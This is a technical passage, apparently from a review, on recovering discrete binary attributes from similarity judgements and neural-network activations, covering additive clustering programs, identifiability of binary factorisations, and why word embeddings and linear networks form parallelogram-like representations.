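*MAPCLUS* (Arabie and Carroll, 1980) first lets an item belong to an attribute to any degree. It improves these degrees gradually, one attribute at a time, while a growing penalty on values other than zero and one pushes them towards one or the other. Finally, it tries every change of one or two memberships, which would be enough to escape the dead end above. Because the penalty would produce two-valued attributes from any table, their presence in the result is not evidence that the data are two-valued.

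Tenenbaum's method assigns probabilities to many possible sets of memberships and alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation. The first step averages over the possible sets, giving more influence to those that fit the similarities better. There are far too many sets to include them all, so the program draws a random sample. The second step finds the weights that best fit this average. The program starts by assuming that the data are very noisy, so that even poorly fitting sets influence the average, and then lowers the assumed noise until nearly all the probability lies on one solution. If it assumed no noise from the start, only the best-fitting set would count, and the method would be effectively the same as the older alternation.

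Tenenbaum tested the program on ten artificial tables of 12 items, which he built from eight known attributes and a little noise. When he asked for eight attributes, the program recovered all eight on the first run for every table. When he asked for 12, it typically gave only eight of the 12 weights clearly above zero.

Ruml went back to working from a single guess but searched more thoroughly for a better one. MAPCLUS fits each attribute to whatever similarity the others leave unexplained, so earlier weights can become out of date. Ruml's program changes one membership at a time and solves for all the weights again after each change. When no change improves the fit, it makes the least harmful one and locks that membership so that it can't undo the change. It repeats this step, checking after each lock whether improving changes now lead to a better solution than before.

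Ruml compared the programs on six tables of human data, each covering between 10 and 30 items. He let the faster programs run repeatedly until the slowest had finished one run. MAPCLUS did best overall among the older programs, and the next table compares it with Ruml's own program.

| Data | Variance explained by MAPCLUS (%) | Variance explained by Ruml's program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, small set | 80 | 80 |
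| Digits | 90 | 91 |
| Relations between industrial workers | 88 | 89 |
| Consonants | 91 | 92 |
| Animals, large set | 74 | 74 |
| Letters | 82 | 76 |

On human data, twenty years of work had brought little improvement. The improvement was larger on artificial tables with up to 128 items. When these contained no noise, Ruml's program reliably recovered the original attributes, while the best of the older programs did so only occasionally. With noise and 32 items, Ruml's program explained 90 per cent of the variance, compared with 83 per cent for MAPCLUS. *Assigning Features using Additive Clustering* (Ruml, 2001) also reports that the MAPCLUS code crashed in 94 per cent of runs with 128 items. Tenenbaum's program failed on every artificial table with 32 or more items, possibly because its default schedule for lowering the noise didn't suit them.

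The older programs ranked differently on artificial tables than on tables of human judgements. Ruml had assigned each artificial attribute to each item with a probability of one half, and he concluded that such tables model real data poorly. Success on them shows that a program can find attributes when they are there, but not that people's judgements contain any.

Solutions with nearly the same fit can also contain different attributes. The consonant data record how often listeners confused 16 English consonants in noise. The published MAPCLUS solution explained 88.3 per cent of the variance with eight attributes, but Arabie and Carroll were dismayed that none of them was the pair of nasals, *m* and *n*. Tenenbaum's eight attributes explained 90.2 per cent and included the nasals. Ruml's explained 91.8 per cent and had the same members as Tenenbaum's, except that the unvoiced consonants also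 included the *sh* sound.

### The digits from 0 to 9

The standard test case is a table of similarities from a 1975 study by Shepard, Kilpatric and Cunningham, in which people judged how similar the digits are as abstract concepts. The table averages the judgments over people and three ways of presenting the digits: as spoken words, numerals and groups of dots. Tenenbaum's program found these eight attributes, with a constant of 0.148.

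| Digits with the attribute | Weight | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | 0.444 | powers of two |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.345 | small |
| 3, 6, 9 | 0.331 | multiples of three |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.291 | large |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.255 | middle |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.216 | odd |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.214 | fairly small |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.172 | fairly large |

The digits 3 and 9 are both multiples of three and both odd, so their predicted similarity is 0.331 + 0.216 plus the constant 0.148, or 0.695. The digits 8 and 9 share only the attribute *large*, so their predicted similarity is 0.291 + 0.148 = 0.439. The model thus makes 9 more similar to 3 than to 8, whereas 9 would be closer to 8 on a map that placed the digits in order along a line.

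This solution explains 90.9 per cent of the variance. The best solution from the original ADCLUS program explained 83.1 per cent with ten attributes, three of which were the near-duplicates {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Lee later found the same eight attributes as Tenenbaum using a different search method, so they are probably the best eight for these data.

### How many attributes?

Adding an attribute never makes the best possible fit worse, so fit alone can't determine how many there should be. Lee charged a price for each one. His program minimises the Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure that combines error with complexity:

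$$\text{BIC} = \frac{E}{\sigma^2} + m\log\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

*E* is the sum of the squared errors, σ is the noise in a typical entry of the table, and $n(n-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. Each extra attribute adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of pairs, which is 3.8 for the 45 pairs of digits, so an attribute is worth including only if it reduces *E* by more than 3.8σ².

Lee's best nine-attribute solution for the digits adds {2, 4, 6, 7, 8} to the eight attributes above and raises the explained variance to 92.8 per cent. The resulting reduction in *E*, estimated from the published weights, is about 0.05. The ninth attribute is therefore worth including if σ is 0.10, when the added penalty is 0.04, but not if σ is 0.15, when the penalty is 0.09.

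The noise in the ratings, σ, can be estimated from how much people's ratings differ, but for the digits only the averages were available. Lee therefore tried σ values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, based on experience with other ratings. In a study of 15 kinship terms, his program usually found five attributes with σ at 0.15, including the nuclear family, the female relatives and the male relatives. With σ at 0.10, it often found nine, the same five plus four pairs: brother and sister, father and mother, aunt and uncle, and nephew and niece. The number of attributes depends partly on how precise the researcher thinks the ratings are.

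Lee acknowledges that this criterion tends to yield too few attributes. When he used the correct noise level for a table built from eight attributes, it often yielded seven, leaving out the one with the smallest weight. The criterion also counts only the weights as parameters, even though the memberships are also fitted.

*A Nonparametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Features From Similarity Judgments* (Navarro and Griffiths, 2007) lets the number of attributes vary and calculates how probable each solution is, given the similarities. This calculation needs a prior probability for each table of memberships, with no maximum number of attributes. The Indian buffet process provides these probabilities. In it, the items are customers at a buffet with infinitely many dishes, and the dishes are attributes.

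The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. The *n*th customer takes each previously tried dish with probability $n_k/n$, where $n_k$ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then takes a random number of new dishes, α/*n* on average. For example, the third customer has a 2/3 chance of taking a dish that both earlier customers took, and a 1/3 chance of taking one that only one of them took. Popular dishes therefore attract more customers, and later customers add fewer new dishes on average. The order of the customers does not affect the probabilities.

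The expected number of dishes, or attributes, is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*). For the ten digits, Navarro and Griffiths set α to 0.5, which gives about 1.5 attributes before any data. Given the similarities, the most probable number was 11, with a probability of 27 per cent, and 93 per cent of the sampled solutions had between 9 and 13. However, they assumed a σ of 0.05, and such a small value also favours more attributes.

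Their method gives a probability for each attribute instead of a single list. *Multiples of three* had a probability of 0.79, *powers of two* 0.70, {0, 1, 2} 0.69 and *odd* only 0.40, so Tenenbaum's list of eight looks more definite than the digit data justify. In children's judgements of the 26 capital letters, by contrast, ten attributes, including {I, L, T} and {D, O, Q}, had probabilities above 0.9.

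Attributes are especially hard to recover from small tables. In simulations with 8 items and 6 true attributes, the most probable number of attributes was 3. It was 7 with 16 items and 8 true attributes, and 10 with 32 items and 10 true attributes. *Latent features in similarity judgments* (Navarro and Griffiths, 2008) gives a longer account of the model.

### Ranges of digits and an underlying continuum

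Five of the eight digit attributes are overlapping runs of consecutive numbers: {0, 1, 2}, {1, 2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, {4, 5, 6, 7, 8} and {6, 7, 8, 9}. If we count only these five, the weight that each digit shares with 4 is as follows.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight shared with 4 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

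Similarity falls in steps on both sides of 4, as it would if people placed the digits along a line and the model could only approximate a gradual decline in steps.

Additive clustering can even fit the similarities between points on a line perfectly. Suppose four items lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the similarity of two items is 3 minus their distance. The attributes {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4}, each with weight 1, reproduce all six similarities exactly. For example, 2 and 3 share two attributes and have a similarity of 2, while 1 and 4 share none and have a similarity of 0. An analyst could not tell from the fit alone that the items came from a continuum. The sign of a continuum is that the attributes form a chain of overlapping ranges, which the analyst can recognise only by knowing the order of the items or working it out from the attributes.

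Navarro and Lee, in *Combining Dimensions and Features in Similarity-Based Representations*, therefore gave the digits both kinds of description at once. In the version with one dimension, each digit has a position $p_i$ on a line as well as a set of attributes, and distance on the line reduces similarity:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk} - |p_i - p_j| + c$$

With one line and four attributes, this model explained 90.0 per cent of the variance, almost as much as the eight attributes did. The line put the digits nearly in order of size. All four attributes were arithmetical: {2, 4, 8}, {3, 6, 9}, {2, 4, 6, 8} and {1, 3, 9}. A map with two dimensions and no attributes explained only 78.6 per cent, so the attributes were still necessary with the line.

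A Bayesian comparison that penalised complexity favoured one dimension over two or three, and slightly favoured four attributes over other numbers. It didn't include a model with attributes and no line, so it didn't test the line directly against the eight attributes. The case for the line therefore rests on its simplicity and on how naturally it describes size.

Adding the line also removed the arithmetical attribute *odd* and introduced *even* and *powers of three*. The attributes recovered by additive clustering can thus depend on whether the model has another way to represent a quantity that varies by degree.

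### Similarities from a neural network

Nobody seems to have published an additive clustering of similarities computed from a neural network. Peterson and Griffiths did part of this. They took the cluster memberships from the zeros and ones of a network's binary layer and solved only for the weights, fitting them to people's similarity ratings.

The similarities can come from sources other than human judgements. Ruml suggested using counts of how often words occur together, and a table of dot products or cosines would also work. A table for the 120 animal photographs from the first section would be slightly smaller than the largest artificial ones Ruml's program handled, so size needn't be a problem for a modest set of items. A table for a vocabulary of thousands of words would be far larger than anything he tried.

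Researchers have less need to start from similarities when they have the network's vectors, because the vectors also contain the directions of the axes, which a similarity table discards. Those who start from similarities can also use graded non-negative dimensions instead of zeros and ones, as *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) did for people's judgements of objects.

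## When do the data determine a single set of attributes?

A researcher who has a network's activations can look for attributes in them directly, without first computing a table of similarities. Alleman and Fusi (2024), in *Unsupervised Learning of Categorical Structure*, write the problem as

$$X = WS^T$$

Here *X* holds the activations, with one column per item and one row per neuron. Each row of *S* uses zeros and ones to record which attributes an item has. Each column of *W* is the direction of one attribute in activation space. An item's activation vector is the sum of the directions of its attributes. The factorisation is semi-binary because *S* contains only zeros and ones, while *W* can contain any numbers.

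Turning the axes in the robin example changed *W* but not *S*, because the turned directions of *animal* and *flies* still add up to the turned robin. The directions can also be at any angle to one another, whereas in additive clustering they are in effect always at right angles.

We can always factorise *X* by giving each item an attribute that no other item has and using the item's own activation vector as that attribute's direction. *S* is then the identity matrix and *W* equals *X*. This also works for random numbers, so the existence of a factorisation doesn't show that the network represents concepts as sets of discrete attributes.

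Many other solutions exist if no item's vector is a weighted sum of the others. *S* can then be any invertible square table of zeros and ones, because $W = X(S^T)^{-1}$ gives suitable directions for any such table. For four such items, 940 different sets of four attributes fit perfectly. The image classifiers in the first section gave 120 photographs vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so all 120 vectors could be independent. If they are, the activations alone rule out almost no sets of 120 attributes.

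### Four equidistant points

Two quite different lists of attributes can also produce the same distances. Suppose a network places a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle all at the same distance from one another.

| Item | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| red square | 1000 | 000 |
| red circle | 0100 | 011 |
| blue square | 0010 | 101 |
| blue circle | 0001 | 110 |

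In the first list, each item has one attribute, which no other item shares. In the second, the three attributes are *blue*, *circle* and *exactly one of the two*. Within each list, any two codes differ in exactly two places, so the squared distance between them is 2. Each set of codes therefore forms the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

One analyst could report four unrelated items, and another could report that the network has learned colour and shape. Both descriptions would fit the distances perfectly, and so would a blend of the two attribute lists with half the weight on each.

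Each item's distance from the origin could distinguish the two lists, since every code in the first has length 1 and the red square in the second has length 0. But subtracting the average activation before the analysis, a common step, removes this difference. The two tetrahedra then differ only by a rotation or reflection.

### Searching for attributes that fit

The data rule out more sets of attributes when the items outnumber the dimensions they span. The four items in the robin example span only three dimensions, and their vectors satisfy the equation car = aeroplane − robin + dog. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the zeros and ones of every attribute must satisfy the same equation. We can therefore choose 0 or 1 for each of three items, calculate the fourth value, and keep the attribute only if that value is also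 0 or 1.

| Robin, dog, aeroplane | Car | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | none (no item has it) |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | *machine* |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | *doesn't fly* |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | impossible |
| 1, 0, 0 | −1 | impossible |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | *flies* |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | *animal* |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | *animal or machine* |

*Matrix factorization with Binary Components* (Slawski, Hein and Lutsik, 2014) presents an algorithm based on this idea. For *r* attributes, it tries about $2^r$ patterns, regardless of the number of items. The equation reduces the number of attributes that four items allow from 15 to five.

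A typical equation with arbitrary coefficients, such as car = 0.37 × robin + 0.81 × dog − 0.24 × aeroplane, has no solution in 0s and 1s except all zeros. An exact factorisation with no more attributes than dimensions is therefore evidence of discrete structure, provided there are more items than dimensions. With noisy activations, however, no pattern gives exactly 0 or 1, so the researcher has to decide how close a value must be to count.

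Limiting the robin example to five possible attributes still doesn't give a unique answer. Any three of them will work unless one is a sum or difference of the other two, which leaves eight possible lists. One consists of *animal*, *machine* and *doesn't fly*, with the directions (1.73, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1.41) and (0, −1, 0) before the turn. Only the original list has directions at right angles to one another, so choosing it, as additive clustering does, would be correct if the network actually represents attributes that way.

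### Rigidity

*Learning Binary Latent Variable Models* (Jaffe, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) gives a condition under which only one list of attributes is possible. Each attribute is a row of zeros and ones in a table, with one entry per item. The table is rigid if every weighted sum of its rows that contains only zeros and ones is either one of the original rows or the row of all zeros. If the table is rigid and the attribute directions are linearly independent, the factorisation is unique apart from the order of the attributes.

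The robin example is not rigid, because *animal* plus *machine* is (1, 1, 1, 1), and subtracting *flies* from this gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which is *doesn't fly*. Adding two items would make it rigid. A kite flies but is neither an animal nor a machine, so it rules out *doesn't fly*, because *animal* plus *machine* minus *flies* is −1 for a kite. A living beetle with an electronic flight controller arguably has all three attributes, so it rules out *animal or machine*, because *animal* plus *machine* is 2 for the beetle.

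The example illustrates a general difficulty with natural categories. If no item has both of two attributes, their sum contains only zeros and ones, so it is a new attribute. If every item with one attribute also has another, as every bird is an animal, their difference is a new attribute, *animal other than a bird*. The data can therefore determine a single set of attributes only if, for any two attributes in it, some item has both, some item has only the first, and some item has only the second.

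In a taxonomy, any two categories are either separate or nested, so no two cross. If the taxonomy has more than one category, the zeros and ones alone never determine a single list of attributes for activations built from it. An analyst needs a further preference, such as for directions at right angles or for attributes that few items have. Even when pairs of attributes do cross, the data may not determine a single list, because combinations of three or more attributes can also produce zeros and ones.

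Jaffe and colleagues note that a table is rigid if, for each attribute, some item has only that attribute and, for each pair of attributes, some item has only those two. With thirty attributes, this condition requires 465 items. A table can also be rigid without all of these items, as the beetle example shows.

Slawski and colleagues studied a stricter version of the problem, in which fewer pure cases are enough to guarantee a unique answer. In terms of activations, they required the attributes' weights for each neuron to add up to one. This restriction suits their application, in which blood samples are mixtures of cell types in different proportions, better than it suits a network. Under this restriction, the answer is unique if the data include, for each attribute, one item that has only that attribute.

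They also considered attributes assigned by tossing a coin for each item. For three such attributes, the first plus the second minus the third is 0 or 1 with probability 3/4 for any given item, but with probability only $(3/4)^m$ for all *m* items. The main term in their bound on the chance of a second solution is $4\binom{r}{3}(3/4)^m$, where *r* is the number of attributes. For eight attributes, this is 4 per cent with 30 items and about 0.01 per cent with 50. Coin tosses produce crossing attributes almost automatically, so these figures are much too low for birds and animals.

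### Finding attributes in noisy activations

Jaffe and colleagues use rigidity both to show that the attributes are unique and to find them. With the right weights, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations is 1 for every item that has a given attribute and 0 for every other item. This sum is $v\cdot x$, where *v* is the vector of weights and *x* is the item's activation vector. If the attributes are rigid, any *v* for which $v\cdot x$ is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for at least one item, reads out one of the true attributes.

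Since zero and one are the only numbers equal to their own squares, every such *v* satisfies

$$\text{average of } x\,(v\cdot x)^2 = \text{average of } x\,(v\cdot x)$$

where both averages run over the items. The right-hand side depends only on the average products of two neurons' activations. The left-hand side depends on the average products of three, which form a three-dimensional table, or tensor. After a change of coordinates that turns the table of two-neuron averages into the identity matrix, the equation becomes

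$$T(u,u) = \lambda u$$

Here *T* is the tensor in the new coordinates, *u* is a vector of length 1, and $T(u,u)$ is the vector we get by combining the tensor with *u* twice. A solution is a vector *u* and a number λ, together called an eigenpair of the tensor. For a true attribute, λ is $1/\sqrt{p}$, where *p* is the share of items that have it. For example, an attribute that a quarter of the items have gives λ = 2.

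The program finds the eigenpairs, converts each *u* back into a *v* and keeps a *v* only if it gives 0 or 1 for every item. This check is necessary because the equation only tests an average. With *d* attributes, a typical tensor of this kind has up to $2^d-1$ eigenpairs, most of which don't correspond to any attribute. A second condition on how the attributes occur together ensures that the numerical search can find the ones that do.

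The averages also make the method robust to noise. Jaffe and colleagues subtract the expected contribution of noise from the averages, and the remaining error in the directions shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items. The algorithm of Slawski and colleagues is often faster on data without noise, but it builds its candidate patterns from only as many items as there are attributes, so noise in those items can spoil the result. The algorithm sometimes failed at high noise levels in the simulations by Jaffe and colleagues.

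Neither method is practical for the number of attributes that a language model might have. Jaffe and colleagues needed just under ten minutes on an ordinary computer for 12 attributes, and the time generally grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Exponential time is avoidable in some cases. *Binary Component Decomposition Part II* (Kueng and Tropp, 2019) describes tractable algorithms that, under a mild condition, factor a matrix into a binary matrix and an unrestricted one.

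The uniqueness theorem also requires at least as many neurons as attributes, because otherwise the attributes' directions can't be linearly independent. It therefore doesn't apply to networks like the toy one that arranged five attributes as a pentagon in a plane. For such networks, the missing information would have to come from sparsity, meaning that each input uses few attributes.

### Word embeddings

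Alleman and Fusi asked whether one can detect and recover discrete structure in the continuous representations of neural models, and answered that it "sort of is" possible. They present one algorithm for low-rank data and another for full-rank data. Low-rank data span fewer dimensions than there are items, like the four items in three dimensions. Equations between the items can then reveal the attributes, as in the table above. In full-rank data, the items' vectors are all independent, so there are no such equations, and choosing one list of attributes over another requires some other criterion.

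They tested the reliability of both algorithms on a large amount of simulated data, then used them to interpret word embeddings, which they chose because they expected the vectors to have some compositional structure, that is, to combine simpler categories. This result shows that factorising the vectors can help people interpret them. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the recovered attributes, since there is no list of true attributes to check them against.

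### Distances as sums of attribute differences

A researcher can also ask whether any list of attributes at all could have produced a table of distances. In the distinctive-features model, where only unshared attributes count, the distance is

$$d_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\,|f_{ik}-f_{jk}|$$

This is also the distance one walks in a city with a rectangular street grid, where the differences along each axis add up. Mathematicians call a space with this distance an ℓ1 space. If we multiply each column of zeros and ones by its weight, the items become points in such a space.

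Conversely, any distances in an ℓ1 space can be written as sums of weighted attribute differences. Suppose three items lie at 1, 2 and 4 on a line. The attribute *above 1.5* with weight 1 and the attribute *above 3* with weight 2 reproduce all three distances. For points with several coordinates, we do the same for each coordinate and add the results. A table of distances is therefore a sum of weighted attribute differences exactly when the items fit into an ℓ1 space, whether their coordinates are two-valued or graded. Testing whether the items fit into such a space can rule out both attributes and graded dimensions, but it cannot distinguish between them.

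An attribute divides the items into those that have it and those that don't, and *n* items allow $2^{n-1}-1$ such divisions. For a small table, a standard linear program can determine whether any non-negative weights for these divisions add up to the given distances. Ten items have 511 divisions and 45 distances, and twenty have 524,287 divisions and 190 distances.

For larger tables, one can look for violations of simpler rules. With up to four items, the triangle inequality is the only requirement, but the distances among five items can satisfy it even when no set of attributes gives those distances. Suppose two items form one group and three form another, with a distance of 2 between items in the same group and 1 between items in different groups. The distances within groups add up to 8 and those between groups to 6. But any attribute separates at least as many pairs between the groups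 as within them, whichever items have it. No sum of attributes can therefore make the total within groups larger than the total between them.

If the attribute directions are at right angles, the relevant numbers for activations are squared distances. These satisfy the triangle inequality only if no three items form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees. Three evenly spaced points on a line violate the inequality, because their squared distances are 1, 1 and 4. Attributes whose directions are at other angles could still produce these points. For example, the codes 00, 10 and 11 reproduce them if both attributes have the same direction.

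Passing the test is weak evidence, because a modest number of vectors without any structure would also pass. Random points in a space with many dimensions are almost equally far apart, and distances that are close enough to equal can be written as sums of attribute differences.

The number of divisions also explains the tetrahedron. Three items have three divisions and three distances, so the distances determine the weights completely. Four items have seven divisions but only six distances, so four is the smallest number of items for which two different lists can fit the same distances.

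More items can restore uniqueness if the attributes are few and varied. *Binary Component Decomposition Part I* (Kueng and Tropp, 2021) studies similarity matrices whose attributes have the values +1 and −1. An attribute raises the similarity of two items if they agree on it and lowers it if they differ. If the weights add up to one, the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ is $1-2d_{ij}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, so these matrices contain the same information as the distances plus the total weight.

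To check their condition for a unique answer, we multiply the columns of each pair of attributes item by item and include a column of ones with the products. If no column in this collection is a weighted sum of the others, the list of attributes is unique, apart from swapping "has" and "lacks". With *k* attributes the collection has $1+k(k-1)/2$ columns, so the condition requires at least that many items. *Linear Independence of Random Boolean Tensor Powers at the Dimension Threshold* proves that for large *k* this minimum is almost always enough when coin tosses decide each item's attributes. This also rules out lists of a different length.

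| Attributes | Minimum number of items |
|---|---|
| 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 29 |
| 10 | 46 |
| 100 | 4,951 |

The digits in the previous section gave eight attributes for only ten items, far fewer than the 29 items this condition requires. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that these eight attributes are the only good list, though they still could be, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and additive clustering uses a somewhat different formula.

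### Deep models with discrete layers

Some statisticians avoid the problem by designing the model so that its attributes are identifiable. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) builds models from several layers of hidden attributes, each either present or absent, with the observed data at the bottom. The attributes in the top layer are random and independent of one another. In each lower layer, an attribute's probability of being present is a weighted sum of the attributes above it, converted to a number between 0 and 1. The observed data can be of any type, such as word counts, pixels or response times.

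Older models with hidden two-valued layers, such as deep belief networks, have a similar design but are usually not identifiable, meaning that different parameters can produce exactly the same data. Two training runs may therefore learn different attributes without either being wrong. Lee and Gu make each layer smaller than the one below it and let each variable depend on only a few of the variables above. They prove that the attributes in every layer are unique up to their order if each attribute has at least three pure children, which are variables in the layer below that depend on it alone.

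If the children are not pure, three per attribute still guarantee uniqueness for all parameter values outside a negligible set. The theorems assume that the number of attributes in each layer is known. In simulations, the fitting method performed well with up to 30 attributes in the layer above the data, which allow about a billion combinations. It also produced a hierarchy of topics from posts in 20 internet newsgroups.

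Pure children are a strong assumption for a trained network. If the observed variables are neurons, each attribute needs three neurons that respond to it and to no other attribute. Rotating the activation space would destroy such neurons, and de Varda and colleagues found that the networks' own axes were only slightly better than random ones. The weaker version is more plausible for a network, but it also assumes that hidden attributes generated the activations as the model specifies.

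Similar requirements appear in other models. In *Boolean* factorisation, an entry in a table of zeros and ones is 1 if at least one attribute connects its row to its column. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that such a factorisation is unique, apart from the order of the attributes, if every attribute has at least one row and one column that belong to it alone.

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves that the data determine a single set of attributes for almost all parameter values under two conditions. First, every attribute must affect some observed variable, and some variables must serve as anchors. Second, the variables that one attribute affects must not all be among those that another affects (the subset condition). The proof extends to attributes with more than two ordered levels, such as low, medium and high, but it then has to exclude further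 exceptional cases.

Lee and Gu also cite proofs that models with continuous hidden variables can be identifiable if all the relationships are linear. A unique solution therefore doesn't show that the hidden variables are two-valued.

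## Why would a neural network learn attributes at all?

The methods in the previous section look for attributes in a network's activations, but ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn any. Training changes continuous weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors, and the activations can take any values that help. If something like attributes appears anyway, it must come from the data, the course of training or the task.

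### Attributes in the statistics of text

With word vectors such as those of Word2Vec and GloVe, if we subtract "man" from "king" and add "woman", the nearest word is often "queen". The four words then form an approximate parallelogram. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this with a model in which every word is a list of binary attributes, and each attribute independently affects how often two words occur together. They took the idea from psychological studies in which people list the features of things.

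An example with two attributes, *royal* and *female*, shows how this works. Let *M* be the number of times two words occur near each other, divided by the number expected by chance. Suppose that agreeing on *royal* multiplies *M* by 1.6 and differing multiplies it by 0.4, while the factors for *female* are 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" agree on *royal* and differ on *female*, so *M* = 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28.

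| *M* | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| queen | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| man | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| woman | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Dividing the row for "king" by the row for "man" gives 4, 4, ¼ and ¼. Dividing "queen" by "woman" gives the same four numbers, because the words in each pair differ only in *royal* and the factor for *female* cancels. Logarithms turn these equal ratios into equal differences.

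To get vectors, let $r$ be +1 for royal words and −1 for the others, and let $f$ do the same for female words. Then

$$\log M_{ij} = \gamma_r r_i r_j + \gamma_f f_i f_j + c$$

where $\gamma_r = \tfrac12\log(1.6/0.4) = 0.69$, $\gamma_f = \tfrac12\log(1.2/0.8) = 0.20$ and *c* is the same for every pair. Apart from this constant, which additive clustering also has, the formula is a dot product of vectors with the coordinates $\sqrt{\gamma_r}\,r$ and $\sqrt{\gamma_f}\,f$. "King" becomes (0.83, −0.45), "man" (−0.83, −0.45), "woman" (−0.83, 0.45) and "queen" (0.83, 0.45). King minus man plus woman is (0.83, 0.45), which is exactly "queen".

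Korchinski and colleagues prove the same result for any number of attributes, however much their strengths differ. If an attribute's two values are not equally common, the formula gains terms that depend on only one of the two words, but each word's vector is still a constant plus a weighted sum of its attribute values, so the parallelograms remain exact.

Without the logarithm they break down. In the example,

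$$M_{ij} = 1 + 0.6\,r_i r_j + 0.2\,f_i f_j + 0.12\,(r_i f_i)(r_j f_j)$$

The last term adds a coordinate for the product $rf$, which records whether a word has exactly one of the two attributes. The same attribute appeared in the second description of the four equidistant shapes. In this coordinate, before scaling, king minus man plus woman gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, whereas "queen" has +1. Vectors built from *M* itself therefore form parallelograms only if they have too few dimensions to include the products. The attributes must also be weak and about equal in strength, because otherwise the product of two strong attributes can outweigh a weak attribute and take its place.

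The model's predictions agree with real text. Korchinski and colleagues built vectors for 10,000 words from Wikipedia and tested them on a standard set of 19,544 analogies, such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats". Vectors based on the logarithms of the ratios did better than vectors based on the raw ratios. They then deleted the co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen", and accuracy barely fell. In the model, this happens because "king" and "queen" still differ in the same way in how often they occur with all the other words.

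A language doesn't have a word for every combination of attributes, but the model also works when many combinations are missing. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words, and the analogies still worked very well after 85 per cent of those words were removed and some noise was added.

A parallelogram shows that the contributions of *royal* and *female* add up, but not that either has only two values. If "duchess" had *r* = 0.3, its first coordinate would be 0.3 × 0.83, and analogies between duchesses and dukes would work just as well. Earlier theories derived parallelograms from words scattered evenly in all directions of a continuous space. Korchinski and colleagues object that such a space would give the table of logarithms equal eigenvalues, meaning that its main patterns would be equally strong, whereas the eigenvalues from real text vary widely. This counts against an even scatter,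 but the eigenvalues would also vary in a continuous space stretched more in some directions than in others. They concede that their model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies.

### How two factors separate during training

A network with several layers learns gradually, so its representation also depends on which patterns it learns first. In 2014, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out exactly how deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, learn. These networks learn each pattern linking inputs to outputs separately, from strongest to weakest. Learning of each pattern is slow at first, then speeds up and levels off.

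Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, used a linear network to study when two binary factors end up with separate directions. Their factors are shape and colour, which give four classes: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Let *s* be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average activation vector of each class is then

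$$\mu = m + s\,a + c\,b + sc\,e$$

where *m* is the overall average, *a* is the direction of shape and *b* the direction of colour. The interaction *e* is whatever remains after shape and colour have each made their contribution. The step from circle to square is $2(a+e)$ among red things and $2(a-e)$ among blue ones. Yang and colleagues define abstraction, α, as the cosine between these two steps. If *a* and *e* are at right angles,

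$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{|e|^2}{|a|^2}$$

When α = 1, the step from circle to square has the same direction for both colours, and the four classes form a parallelogram. When the four classes are equally far apart, *a* and *e* have the same length and α = 0. The interaction is the noise here, and ν is the noise-to-signal ratio.

During training, the strength λ of each pattern (shape, colour or interaction) grows according to

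$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,xy\,\lambda}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2}$$

Here *x* and *y* are the strengths of that pattern in the inputs and in the targets, the outputs that the network should produce. The constant γ is larger when training penalises large output weights less. While λ is small, it grows exponentially. When it is large, the right-hand side is close to $2xy/(\gamma\lambda)$, so $\lambda^2$ grows in proportion to *xy* and λ in proportion to $\sqrt{xy}$. The ratio of interaction to shape therefore approaches $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the ratios of noise to signal in the inputs and the targets. The final abstraction is

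$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

| Noise ratio in the inputs | Noise ratio in the targets | Final abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Clean targets are enough for perfect abstraction, even if the inputs are tangled, and clean inputs are also enough. But because of the square root, even a little noise reduces abstraction substantially, as the second row shows. Targets that label shape and colour separately contain no interaction. A language model's targets are the words that come next in the text, and Yang and colleagues note that the noise ratio of these targets may not be negligible.

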